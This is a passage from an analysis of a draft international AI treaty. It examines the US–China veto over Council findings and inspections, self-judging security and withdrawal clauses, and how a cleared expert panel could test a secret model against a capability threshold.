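The larger problem is the voting rule, because the Council could act only if its two initial members, the United States and China, both agreed. Suppose the United States accused a Chinese company of a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit for a ban, and China replied that the run was actually four separate projects, each below the limit. China could block both a finding of violation and a challenge inspection, since both require consensus. Either the United States or China could also protect a third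 country accused of a violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

Before training starts, a run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can veto it. A developer with a weak case, and a government willing to protect it, therefore have a reason not to ask for approval, because the inspectors may block a doubtful run that is declared in advance, but the same run may never count as a violation if someone discovers it afterwards.

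If the Council deadlocks, a party with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence can still take Protective Actions, because these do not require a prior finding from the Council. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto criticism of their own actions. In a dispute between the two, each could end up deciding for itself what the treaty covers, and the actions open to them include military force. Scher and colleagues hope the deadlines are short enough for states to wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

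The vetoes are reasonable because neither country is likely to join a treaty under which others could vote to shut down its AI industry, and the treaty would fail if either stayed out. Drafters could keep both states on the Council but let the technical body's findings stand unless both rejected them, so that an accused state could not block a finding alone. The World Trade Organization has a similar rule. Its members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it or one side appeals.

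Even that arrangement might not last. The United States began blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body in 2017, and the body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. Washington and Beijing would probably accept a reversed default more readily for inspections and temporary pauses than for sanctions.

### Letting states judge their own security

A state can also keep control of a definition through a security exception. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, such as war. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging, because the words "it considers" leave the decision to the state. The United States says that no panel can review its use of this exception. In 2019 a WTO panel disagreed, ruling in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that it could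 check whether an emergency existed and whether the state had acted in good faith.

Governments have good reasons to want such clauses. The evidence for a security decision is often secret intelligence, and judges are poorly placed to weigh military risks. A legislature may also refuse to ratify a treaty that could stop its country from defending itself.

The danger is much greater in an AI treaty than in a trade agreement, because catastrophic AI risk is itself a security matter and most trade disputes are not. A government could say that it considered a prohibited model necessary because a rival might be building one, and the rival could say the same. The definition would then restrain neither of them, even though its wording had not changed.

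The effect of self-judging words depends on where they appear in the treaty. In the whaling convention, "thinks fit" applied to the conditions of a permit, so Japan could not use it to decide what counted as research. The draft by Scher and colleagues puts its self-judging words in the withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same wording. A state that withdraws has to give notice, so the others can respond, whereas a state that relies on a self-judging exception can stay in the treaty and go on inspecting its rivals while ignoring the ban.

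If powerful states insist on more than a right to withdraw, drafters could let them decide for themselves which information they must disclose, but not which models the treaty covers. The drafters would then have to specify what happens when a state withholds the evidence needed to apply the definition.

### When the evidence is a secret model

Suppose the model that completed 46 of the 100 biology tasks is unreleased and its government treats the test results as secret. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would test declared models itself and could give the parties a summary, but no party would get access to a model it had not trained unless the owner agreed. Another article requires the body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. The draft does not reconcile the two provisions. If the second prevails, the Council's members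 would see each other's detailed results, while a third country might have to argue its case from a summary.

The accuser would say the testers had not tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and the accused would reply that 46 is less than half. Neither could prove its point to the other parties without revealing the prompts, the answers and perhaps a recipe for a pathogen.

A court would have limited means of getting evidence. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice asked Britain for naval orders. Britain refused on grounds of secrecy, and the court did not hold this against it. If a tribunal treated a secret model the same way, the model's owner could win by withholding it.

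A small panel of security-cleared experts, chosen before any dispute and from neither side, would have a better chance. The developer would first register a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so the panel could confirm it was testing the right model. The panel would run the agreed tests, try other ways to bring out the model's abilities, and tell the parties only whether the model met the definition and how certain the panel was.

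The treaty would also have to specify what happens if a government refuses access. The whaling judgment is a starting point, because the court expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its decision. An AI treaty could go further and let the panel presume that an untested model is covered. States would find this easier to accept if the consequence were a pause or stronger safeguards rather than a finding that they had broken the treaty.

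When a result is too close to call, the panel could apply the same presumption and continue testing. If the model completed 460 of 1,000 tasks, the plausible range would narrow to 43–49 per cent, and the panel could report that the model fell below the threshold on those tests.
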